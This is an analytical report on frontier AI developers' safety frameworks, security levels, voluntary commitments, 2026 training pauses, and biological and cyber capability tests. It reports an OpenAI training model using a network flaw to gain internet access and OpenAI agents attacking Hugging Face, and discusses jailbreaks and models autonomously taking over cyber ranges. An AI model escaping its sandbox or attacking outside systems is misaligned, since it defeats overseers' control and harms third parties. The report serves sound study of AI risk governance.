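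Google starts earlier, when a model reaches an alert threshold, but specifies less in advance. Staff assess how close the model is to the critical level and draw up a response plan. Most plans will involve safeguards, but Google may wait until a model reaches the critical level to choose them, because it cannot always anticipate what will suit future models. For misuse thresholds, it requires deployment safeguards only for external release. It considers background checks and access restrictions enough to deal with misuse by its own staff. Google doesn't say who makes the final decision or who could overrule it.

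### Protecting the weights

Google bases its security recommendations on a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the research organisation RAND. Each level is defined by the attackers that a developer could probably stop from stealing a model.

| RAND level | Attackers the developer could probably stop | Thresholds for which Google recommends it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | None |
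| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Level "2+" for biological and similar weapons, cyberattack and manipulation |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Substantial acceleration of AI research |
| 4 | Standard operations by the leading state hacking organisations | Full automation of AI research |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | None |

Level 2+ is Google's own addition, which builds on level 2 with measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. Google follows RAND's goals for each level but not its lists of concrete measures. It may also accept security below the recommended level, for example if that security matches what other companies apply to similar models.

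Anthropic recommends that the whole industry meet roughly level 4 for novel weapons and for automated AI research, but it doesn't promise to do so itself. OpenAI doesn't use the scale. It lists its own practices for High models, including strict limits on access, round-the-clock monitoring and independent audits.

Google argues for stopping at 2+ for biological weapons because the people who would gain most from the model's help are unlikely to be skilled at stealing it. Anthropic used related reasoning in May 2025, when it excluded sophisticated insiders from its ASL-3 security standard. It was concerned about large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and it thought a universal jailbreak was more likely to cause this than theft was.

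Neither argument fully accounts for what can happen after a theft. The thief and the person who builds the weapon can be different people. If one capable thief published the weights, everyone would have access to a model without safeguards, and the developer could not take it back, whereas it can usually patch a jailbreak.

### How firm the wording is

The firmest promises in these documents are about procedure, and someone with access to the company could check whether each had been kept. Anthropic promises to publish Risk Reports on schedule and show the unredacted versions to at least 200 employees. OpenAI promises to run its automated tests on every covered model before deployment and send the results to its Safety Advisory Group. Google promises to assess each new frontier model before its first external release, except for low-risk releases such as those to a few trusted testers.

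Other passages state aims. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, introduced in February 2026, lists goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic describes them as "not hard commitments but rather public goals" and will grade itself on them. The company "will strive" not to lower a goal merely because it has missed it. Google "aims" to inform governments if a model at a critical level poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety.

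Developers mostly decide for themselves how much safety the public gets. OpenAI must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm and Google must reduce it to an "acceptable" level, and each company judges whether it has succeeded. OpenAI lists many possible safeguards and ways to test them in its framework, but warns readers not to treat the list as a checklist.

A company can easily move a deadline that it has set for itself, even a precise one. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for eliciting a model's abilities. It judged the risk minimal and extended the interval to six months. The longer interval may well have produced better tests, since Anthropic had complained that the old one forced its staff to rush.

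Coggins and colleagues (2025) argue that OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices. The framework's decision-making rules support this claim. The chief executive can reject the advisory group's recommendation or act without one, and the board's committee is not obliged to intervene. OpenAI could therefore release a model rated High to the public with whatever safeguards the chief executive considered sufficient.

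In OpenAI's defence, no company could pass this test with a document it is free to rewrite. OpenAI states without qualification that it will not deploy a High model until it has sufficiently minimised the risk. It also promises to publish its reasoning and describe the safeguards, although it may redact or summarise them. A chief executive who overrode the advisers would have to justify the decision publicly or break another promise. Employees may request a summary of the advisers' recommendation, so the disagreement would be hard to hide from staff. These commitments discourage OpenAI from skipping a safeguard but don't prevent it, so Coggins and colleagues are right about the guarantee.

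### Anthropic's change of February 2026

Anthropic used to make a stronger commitment. In October 2024 it still described its policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced this with plans for the company itself and recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic expects to carry out its own plans whatever its rivals do. It will promote the recommendations, but it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

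Anthropic's recommendations for developers and its plans for itself differ most for automated AI research. It recommends that a developer at this threshold show that its model would not make users, thieves or malicious employees significantly more able to cause a catastrophe. The controls should apply to everyone up to the chief executive. Anthropic itself plans to complete ambitious research projects on security, log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for problems, assess Claude's alignment, and become better at finding jailbreaks than the outsiders in its bug bounty programme. It will also publish the results.

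The recommendation describes how safe the model should be, while the plan mostly describes work that Anthropic will do. Anthropic says it expects to meet its own recommendation for known weapons and for misalignment, but it does not say this for novel weapons. For automated research, it expects only to lead the industry in reducing risk.

Its reason for the change is a collective-action argument:

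1. The total risk of an AI catastrophe depends on what several developers do.
2. Society should care about that total, and not about any one company's share.
3. If a careful developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public.
4. This has not happened yet, but it is likely enough to prepare for.
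5. Anthropic should therefore not bind itself to safeguards that it would have to maintain regardless of what its rivals did.

Few people would dispute the first two steps. The third is harder to accept because a company at the frontier also pushes it forward. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, acknowledges this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). His answer is a "Race to the Top", in which rivals adopt a company's safety practices because they compete with it for staff and customers, and he thinks this works best when that company is in the lead.

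Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic also pushes its rivals to race towards superintelligence. He considers that a poor trade because he finds even Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate". He also points out that, by Amodei's own account, a company in second place can get others to raise their standards.

Another objection is that Anthropic broke its word. The promise to pause was meant to bind the company when pausing would be expensive, and Anthropic withdrew it before the situation it feared had arisen. If a company can drop a commitment once it looks likely to matter, outsiders should have less trust in similar commitments from other developers.

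Anthropic can reply that it always called the policy a living document and that it changed it openly. A company that no longer intends to keep a promise should say so early. But these points are a defence of Anthropic's honesty, and they don't make voluntary commitments look any more reliable.

Anthropic could also have taken the less drastic option of keeping the promise and adding METR's 2023 escape clause, which required a developer that continued because of its rivals to admit that doing so was no longer safe. Version 3.4 retains part of this idea, as it requires Anthropic to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the total risk.

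The public goals in the Roadmap are supposed to keep up the pressure that the old promise provided. By 2 April, less than six weeks after the new policy took effect, Anthropic had achieved two of them. It had launched its ambitious security projects and completed an internal report on how different data retention policies could improve its safeguards. Both steps are useful, but a company can launch a project or finish a report without making any model safer. Anthropic has since replaced the first goal with more detailed ones for the projects themselves.

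### Marginal risk and what rivals do

Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds to what other developers' models already pose. Suppose attackers using existing models succeed in 4 percent of their attempts, and a new model would raise this to 5 percent. The absolute risk is then 5 percent, and the marginal risk is one percentage point.

This comparison matters because strict safeguards on one model achieve little if attackers can get the same help from another. Its weakness is that small contributions add up. If five companies in turn each release a model that adds one percentage point, the success rate rises from 4 to 9 percent, although each company can truthfully say that its own model added little.

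All three companies allow for marginal risk, under different conditions:

- **OpenAI** may relax its safeguards if it rigorously confirms that a rival has released a High or Critical model without comparable ones. It must judge that this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and remain more protective than the rival.
- **Anthropic** must get the approval of its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust if marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to proceed. If it considers the industry's absolute risk high, it must also publish a comparison with competitors, the benefits of continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.
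- **Google** may count other companies' models when it decides whether its own deployment safeguards and security are adequate. It sets no special conditions for doing so.

OpenAI's conditions are the strictest as written, but they don't cover every way rivals can influence a decision. The Safety Advisory Group also considers the "baseline risk from other deployments" whenever it judges whether safeguards are sufficient, and OpenAI doesn't commit to acknowledging this publicly. Safeguards that only have to be more protective than a careless rival's may also still be weak.

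Anthropic's policy also has an appendix of commitments that depend on its competitors. These commitments cover three scenarios, two of which concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research.

If Anthropic has or is about to have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It no longer has to delay if it stops believing it has a significant lead. If instead it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their efforts to reduce risk, and delay until it does. If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily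 delay development or deployment to do so.

These scenarios leave out probably the most common case, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless or secretive. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which scenario applies. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post from after Anthropic's stock market listing, repeats its author's objection to an earlier Anthropic pledge to slow down if every rival did the same: it "never has to be kept, because one of them never will". The same objection applies to any commitment that requires strong evidence about all competitors. It applies less to the scenario in which Anthropic is clearly ahead, but a close race rules that scenario out too.

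### What the companies did in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped or delayed some of their work in the second half of 2026, though OpenAI had the stronger obligation to do so.

OpenAI's first pause came in early August, when it suspended some work on Astra. Its framework arguably required the pause. The framework requires extra safeguards during development for any model that the company forecasts will reach the Critical level, and OpenAI could not rule out that level for Astra.

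The wider slowdown followed on 18 August. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company was pausing frontier training efforts and moving resources to safety. The pause covered two weeks of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on models meant for deployment. OpenAI kept its largest planned such run on hold until 28 August. It cited the evidence about Astra and the July incident in which its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The framework has no rule that would stop the training of other models after an incident, so this part of the pause seems to have gone beyond what the framework requires.

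According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a research model in training used a flaw in the network settings on 20 September to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again stopped work, halting the training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. OpenAI's framework requires it to review whether its safeguards are sufficient if it finds that they are not working as expected, but does not explicitly require a halt during the review. OpenAI says that it accepted a competitive disadvantage without knowing whether other companies applied comparable standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Anthropic had cited the same problem when it gave up its promise.

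OpenAI has changed its practices faster than its framework. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, OpenAI said that it now trains frontier models without live internet access, monitors all internal deployments that use tools, and requires a safety review before a model advances to the next stage. It had also held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the extra computation needed for the new monitoring at about 20 percent.

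OpenAI announced a rewritten Preparedness Framework in August, but it does not seem to have appeared by the start of December. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September), OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and said it was working on a framework to codify such practices.

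The delay matters because OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. Instead, it rated Astra Critical under the old version, whose main instruction for that level is to halt until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI described the safeguards it required for Astra in a blog post on the day it announced the rating. That may satisfy the instruction, but the framework has no Critical standard that an outsider could check the safeguards against.

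The old framework and OpenAI's new practice may also differ on who reviews decisions. Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group reviews every covered deployment, but in November OpenAI wrote that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the group. The looser wording could reflect the larger number of decisions that OpenAI now makes during training. A published rewrite of the framework would resolve the question.

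Anthropic's policy gave it more freedom. On 31 August, the company announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. It took a larger step in the autumn, when it postponed the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, from November to January 2027. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reported the delay, citing Amodei's essay of 30 November.

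The delay will last at least six weeks, and Anthropic says it will extend the delay if security and alignment have not improved enough by January. Small-scale research continues in the meantime. Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, and more than 100 others will follow. As an experiment, after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using that model for research on making later models more capable.

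Version 3.4 does not appear to have required any of this. The commitment to delay when Anthropic is ahead applies only if there is clear evidence that no competitor is close, which would be hard to claim a few months after Astra's release. The commitment to match careful competitors requires strong evidence that all of them have contained the risk. Anthropic's finding that it had met its threshold for AI research is also an unlikely cause, because it dates from 10 November and, according to Tech Trenches, Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in a filing on 26 October. Amodei calls the company's measures "voluntary and unilateral". Since April, the policy has explicitly allowed Anthropic to pause even when it doesn't have to.

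These steps count against the most cynical view of the frameworks, that companies never slow down when doing so would put them at a disadvantage. They also complicate Anthropic's collective-action argument, because a company that believed any lone pause would let careless rivals take the lead would not have delayed its next model by six weeks. A short delay is evidently tolerable, but the argument is stronger for the long or indefinite pause that the old policy could have required.

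Outsiders have little way to check the delay. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see the training begin. It accepts that something was delayed, because a false statement to investors carries legal risk, but notes that Anthropic kept shipping products in the meantime.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, welcomes Amodei's essay but thinks the delay is too small. He argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and probably an agreement with China. He wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible while governments negotiate. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first, but writes that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely. Under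 the current policy, Anthropic itself would make that decision, and it will also decide whether to start training in January.

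## Tests for biological and chemical weapons capability

As Karnofsky's example showed, developers have to test models on substitutes for making a biological weapon, and every substitute leaves out part of what an attacker would need to do. Most of the tests concern biology. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the company prioritizes biological tests because biological threats are potentially more severe than chemical ones, and it uses the results to rate models for both kinds of threat.

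### What the substitutes measure

The cheapest tests are questions about knowledge. OpenAI wrote long-form questions on each stage of creating a biological threat with Gryphon Scientific, a firm with experience of dangerous pathogens, and had another model grade the answers. ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and carry out tasks, scored above 20 percent at every stage. The result suggests that the model can find sensitive information and put it together, but the test doesn't measure whether a novice would know what to ask or notice a wrong answer.

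Troubleshooting questions are closer to laboratory work, where experiments often fail and a beginner may not know why. The best-known set is the Virology Capabilities Test, made by the biosecurity group SecureBio. Each question describes an experiment, often with an image, and the model has to work out what went wrong or what to do next. According to TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, the questions cover knowledge that matters for competent laboratory work and is hard to find on the web. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 48 percent on the test.

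Such a score means little without a human comparison, and the comparisons point in different directions. OpenAI reported three for ChatGPT agent and earlier models:

| Test | Human scores | Models' scores |
|---|---|---|
| 350 virology troubleshooting questions from SecureBio | 40% on average | All above the average, including the much older GPT-4o |
| 108 questions about errors planted in published laboratory protocols | 42% for the median expert, 54% for the experts' consensus | All below both |
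| Questions on troubleshooting and unwritten know-how | 63% for an expert at the 80th percentile, 80% for the consensus | All above the first, none above the second |

Taken alone, the first row suggests that models had overtaken people at this work, but the second suggests that they still trailed an ordinary scientist. In addition, an expert has already described the problem in technical language in all of these tests, whereas a novice in a laboratory has to notice that something is wrong and then describe it.

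In a planning exercise, a person or a model writes out how to do a longer task from beginning to end, and experts grade the plan. This can show whether the steps fit together, whereas most earlier biology benchmarks, according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), tested what a model knew from a single query. But nobody has to carry out the plan, and a plan that looks right to a grader can still fail in the laboratory.

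In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from a model and then judge how useful that help would be. OpenAI gave seven experts three to five hours each with a helpful-only version of ChatGPT agent, which does not refuse harmful requests. They rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10. They also found that it gave incorrect details that could set back even a semi-experienced person by months and cost thousands of dollars.

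Experts can find problems that nobody thought to write a question about. But the result depends on the opinions of a few people, who may fill gaps in the model's advice without noticing that a novice would be stuck.

### Measuring uplift

An uplift trial measures how much better people do with the model than without it. Researchers assign people at random to two groups, give only one group the model, and set both the same task. If success means finishing the task, then:

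uplift = success rate with the model ÷ success rate without it

If 30 of 100 novices succeed with the model and 20 of 100 without it, the uplift is 1.5. The uplift is also 1.5 if only 3 succeed with the model and 2 without it, but then one lucky participant could explain the difference. A trial of a very hard task, where few people succeed, therefore needs many participants, and some earlier uplift studies had only 8 to 10.

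Some trials report a ratio of grades instead. In Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4, participants planned how to acquire a biological weapon. Techzim's *Claude Opus 4 Pushes Boundaries* (2025) reports that plans by people with the model scored 2.53 times as high as plans by people with only the internet. That ratio could mean average grades of 25 and 10 out of 100, or of 89 and 35. In the first case, both groups might have written plans that would never work. The ratio also doesn't measure how much more likely a real attack would be to succeed.

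### The largest laboratory trial

For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people to be tested on physical laboratory work. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. They spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. Seventy-seven participants could use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the developers' safety classifiers off. The other 76 had only the internet.

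Participants worked on five tasks that simulated how a scientist produces a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. Three of the tasks formed the core of this process. The researchers gave participants goals but no instructions, and the staff who judged the results did not know which participants had used an AI model.

Four people with models (5.2 percent) and five without (6.6 percent) completed the core sequence. The uplift, meaning the ratio of the two success rates, was 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible with models cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it. If two more people in the model group had finished, that group would have had the higher success rate.

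Hong and colleagues designed the trial expecting much higher success rates, about 40 percent with models and 19 percent without. They calculated that, with so few successes, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, so a failure to find an effect is weak evidence that there was none.

Other results suggest that the models may have helped. In cell culture, the first of the three core tasks, 68.8 percent of people succeeded with models and 55.3 percent without, a difference just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. The people with models also got further through the tasks, with a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

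After the trial, the researchers fitted a statistical model to the results of all five tasks and estimated that access to language models multiplied the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4 (95 percent interval 0.74 to 2.62). This estimate uses more of the data, but the researchers chose the method after seeing how few people had finished. The interval also includes 1, which would mean no uplift.

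The trial therefore neither establishes uplift nor rules it out. A modest benefit seems most likely, and a very large one seems unlikely for novices of this kind. Even the upper limit of 2.62 doesn't settle whether a model is below a threshold such as Anthropic's, because Anthropic gives no number for "significantly help".

The models available in the trial included Opus 4, which had produced the 2.53 ratio for written plans. The two figures aren't directly comparable because participants could choose among models and the tasks were different. But the contrast is a good reason not to treat better plans as better laboratory results.

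The findings also apply only to models from mid-2025. Participants had GPT-5 for only about the last two weeks and did most of their work with earlier models. No comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models seems to have appeared.

Anthropic has run a trial in which people wrote virology protocols with help from Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026. According to an unofficial summary on JC AI Wiki, their protocols had an average of 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.5 for people using the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 and 11.6 for people with only the internet. That is a substantial improvement, but if one critical failure is enough to stop a protocol from working, as the name suggests, a protocol with four would still fail.

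### From evidence to classification

Anthropic and OpenAI both applied stronger safeguards in 2025 without claiming to have shown that a model could help a novice make a weapon.

Anthropic acted first, releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 as its first model under ASL-3 protections. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had prepared these protections while its best model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, still didn't need them. The evidence for the decision included the planning trial, Anthropic's other tests of virology and weapons knowledge, and its expert red-teaming. Anthropic later called the decision precautionary. Performance had improved enough that the company could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training who were trying to develop such weapons.

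In July, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as having High capability in biology and chemistry, the first time it had given a product that rating, according to Fortune. OpenAI wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. ChatGPT agent did no better than earlier models on virology troubleshooting. It scored highest of the models on laboratory protocols, but still below the median expert.

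OpenAI gave the rating because its previous models were already close to the threshold, and it thought a series of small improvements could push a model over it. This is sensible because small improvements can add up, which is also the reason to compare each model with a fixed baseline. OpenAI later gave the same rating to GPT-5's reasoning model and, in August 2026, to its updated GPT-5.6 models.

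By 2026 the harder question was whether models could help people make novel weapons. Anthropic's thresholds are CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Anthropic had treated Claude Opus 5 the same way in July.

The two findings are based on different kinds of evidence. Models seem to have reached CB-1 because they know a great deal and can explain it usefully. According to the unofficial summary *CB Threat Models*, Anthropic thought Mythos Preview had probably crossed this threshold because it could give specific, actionable information that saved even experts substantial time.

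The evidence that these models fall short of CB-2 is mostly about their poor scientific judgment. The experts who tested Mythos Preview found that it misjudged how complex an experiment should be, over-engineered its plans, and was poor at telling feasible ideas from infeasible ones. Anthropic also found several disqualifying weaknesses in the later Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 in these tests and did not improve on several of those weaknesses. Anthropic says they limit Opus 5.5's ability to substitute for scarce human expertise.

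As its models improved, Anthropic became less sure that they fell below the CB-2 threshold. In June 2026 it said this judgment was much less clear for Mythos 5 than for previous models, though it later placed Mythos 5.1 below the threshold too. It released Opus 5.5 with the same expanded biological safeguards as its Fable models, even though it had not found that any of them reached CB-2.

A more basic problem with the finding is that a competent scientist could correct a model's over-engineered plans and still benefit from the rest of its work, even if the model is a poor replacement for a leading scientist. In June, Anthropic thought that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, yet still judged it below CB-2.

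The wording of the threshold allows both statements to be true. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the definition used to focus on whether a model could assist moderately resourced teams with expert support, and version 3.3 changed this to whether it could functionally replace world-leading specialists. Anthropic called the change a clarification, but replacing a specialist is harder for a model than assisting a team, and Anthropic might have found it more difficult to keep Mythos 5 below the threshold under the old wording.

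In *Claude Opus 5*, Mowshowitz raised a related doubt about how Anthropic matches safeguards to capabilities. Opus 5 appeared marginally better than Mythos 5 at virology, so he asked why Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, would need stronger biological classifiers than Opus 5. Anthropic answered that Opus 5 was weaker in other ways, including its tendency to over-engineer. Again, the decision depended on an assessment of judgment, which is much harder for outsiders to check than a test score.

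### Do the tests overstate or understate the risk?

Sceptics argue that the tests overstate the risk because they leave out the physical work. An attacker has to obtain materials, set up a laboratory and do delicate work by hand, and a model that answers questions well may be little help with this. Epoch AI, a research organisation, concluded that the existing tests did not provide strong evidence that language models can enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. It thought physical uplift studies would probably be needed to answer the sceptics.

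The trial by Hong and colleagues gives the sceptics some support. Models often produced incorrect genetic sequences and recommended the wrong reagents. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because physical techniques are easier to learn by watching. The trial also left out two of the obstacles that sceptics emphasise, since participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to acquire their materials.

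But hands-on skill may be less of a barrier than sceptics suppose. Researchers had expected novices to find cell culture difficult because scientists traditionally learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the novices who had only the internet succeeded. This is also a reason to doubt that novices need a model for this. Models may also help people obtain materials. In a computer-based SecureBio exercise, ChatGPT agent partly succeeded at a task that would help someone obtain a pathogen. Despite its criticisms, Epoch AI thought Anthropic was largely justified in activating ASL-3 because the tests made the danger plausible.

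Other critics worry that the tests understate the risk, because testers may not get a model's best performance. SecureBio had this problem with ChatGPT agent, which apparently changed during testing and began to answer after about 15 seconds of reasoning instead of running long searches. On some questions it scored below the older o3. In Hong and colleagues' trial, 40 percent of the people with models never uploaded an image for analysis, although images could have shown the model what was going wrong. A determined attacker might learn to use the models better than people who had four hours of training.

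However, effort alone may not make much difference. Participants who used models more heavily were not significantly more successful at cell culture. OpenAI tested versions of ChatGPT agent that did not refuse requests, using experts who knew what to ask. It still described the results as a lower bound on the model's capability, which seems right, but nobody knows how far above that bound the true capability is.

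A more serious gap is the lack of controlled evidence about skilled users. OpenAI's experts thought that ChatGPT agent would particularly benefit graduate students and researchers moving between fields, who had laboratory experience and could recognise bad advice. The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users* says that Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had stopped several attempts by scientists to use its models for research that could have contributed to biological weapons. Anthropic could not always tell whether the purpose was weapons or legitimate medicine. It said that Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 could not give such scientists meaningful help with dangerous research, but that its newer models could handle far more complex scientific work.

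Skilled people are few and need less help, which is a good reason to test novices. But experts still need to be considered, because a small improvement in an expert's already substantial chance of success could add more risk than a tenfold improvement in a novice's negligible one.

The sceptics have the better case about novices using the models of 2025, because the only large laboratory trial found that novices gained at most a modest benefit. Their case is much weaker for skilled users of the 2026 models, where the evidence is mostly expert opinion. A laboratory trial with trained biologists, harmless materials and current models would help. Its results would have to come out quickly, because Hong and colleagues published six months after their last session, and developers had released more capable models by then.

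## Tests for cyberattack capability

Testers can let a model attack computers they own, but they can't build a real biological weapon to check whether a model's advice works. Cyber tests can therefore come much closer to the real harm than biological tests can. This also makes them riskier to run, because a model that is good at breaking into computers may break into ones outside the test.

### Three kinds of test

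The simplest tests are short security puzzles called capture-the-flag challenges. Testers hide a piece of text, the flag, in a system with a weakness, and the model must find and exploit the weakness to retrieve the flag. A computer can mark the answers, so testers can run many puzzles with little effort. But each puzzle covers only one or a few skills, while a real attack can require dozens of steps across many machines.

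Other tests use flaws in real software. In ExploitBench, a model receives known flaws and must write exploits, which are programs that take advantage of them. In FrontierCyber, the testing company Irregular gives models security objectives on real software and hardware. These tests show whether a model can defeat the security of products that people use, and sometimes the model finds a flaw that nobody had reported. But a model may have read about a known flaw during training, and some tasks may be impossible. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, another test of this kind, had never been solved by any model, so nobody knows the highest achievable score.

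The most demanding tests are cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model must take over from start to finish. A range tests whether the model can plan, keep track of what it has learned and recover from mistakes over many hours. Ranges take a long time to build, so there are few of them, and testers usually give each model only about ten attempts.

### How models outgrew the easier tests

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) grades its puzzles by difficulty, up to expert level. Models' success rate on apprentice-level tasks rose from under 9 percent in 2023 to about 50 percent in 2025, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. No model completed an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on these tasks 73 percent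 of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

By then the best models scored about the same on the puzzles. Mythos Preview completed more than 85 percent of apprentice-level tasks, but UC Today noted that several other models did about as well. On the hardest set, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4 percent and Mythos Preview 68.6 percent, according to Digital Today.

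Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that some sceptics cited GPT-5.5's similar scores as evidence that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger of Mythos Preview. The similar scores are a good reason to doubt that Mythos Preview was unique, but not to think it harmless, since both models could have the dangerous ability.

AISI also measured models by the length of the tasks they could complete. It estimated how long each task would take a human expert, then worked out the length at which a model would succeed 80 percent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes. In February 2026, AISI estimated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024.

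Models soon became too capable for this measure too. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at the six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more. GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time, and completed the sixth after AISI removed its limit on how much text the model could process. AISI had kept that limit low so that it could compare models over time. Without the limit, the models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a task length.

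Once every leading model passes a test, developers need a harder one, and until they have it they cannot rule the capability out.

### The UK's cyber ranges

AISI's first harder test was The Last Ones, a range in which the model must complete 32 steps to take over a company's network. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps per attempt, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The range therefore distinguished between models that had performed similarly on the apprentice-level puzzles.

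| Range | Model | Attempts completed |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version, May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5, May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version, May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol, December 2026 | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra, December 2026 | 11 of 11 |
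| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra, December 2026 | 12 of 12 |

Ten attempts are too few for fine comparisons. If two models were equally good, a gap at least as large as 3 versus 6 successes would appear by chance more than a third of the time. The newer Mythos Preview also finished Cooling Tower, a range focused on industrial systems that no model had completed before, which is better evidence that it had improved. Even 3 successes out of 10 matter for judging danger, though, because an attacker who can try repeatedly needs to succeed only once.

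The Last Ones is much easier to attack than a well-defended network. It has no defenders watching for intruders and little defensive software. A model is not penalized for setting off alerts, and it starts with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to gain. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself, but AISI could not say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

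AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a range with stronger defences and no planted route for the attacker. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December, AISI announced that two models had solved it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, as Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. If the true success rate were 78 percent, 12 successes in a row would happen only about 5 percent of the time, so GPT-6.2 Astra is probably very reliable on this network.

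GPT-6.2 Astra's runs took a median of about 15 hours and cost a median of $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Testers can still compare the two models by time and cost, but success on the range no longer distinguishes them.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several reasons for caution. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network ran automated protection, but no person or AI system responded to the attack, and AISI had to turn off one standard Windows defence because it didn't work well in the simulation. The network was small, with no real users and none of the cloud services that most organisations rely on. A configuration error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended.

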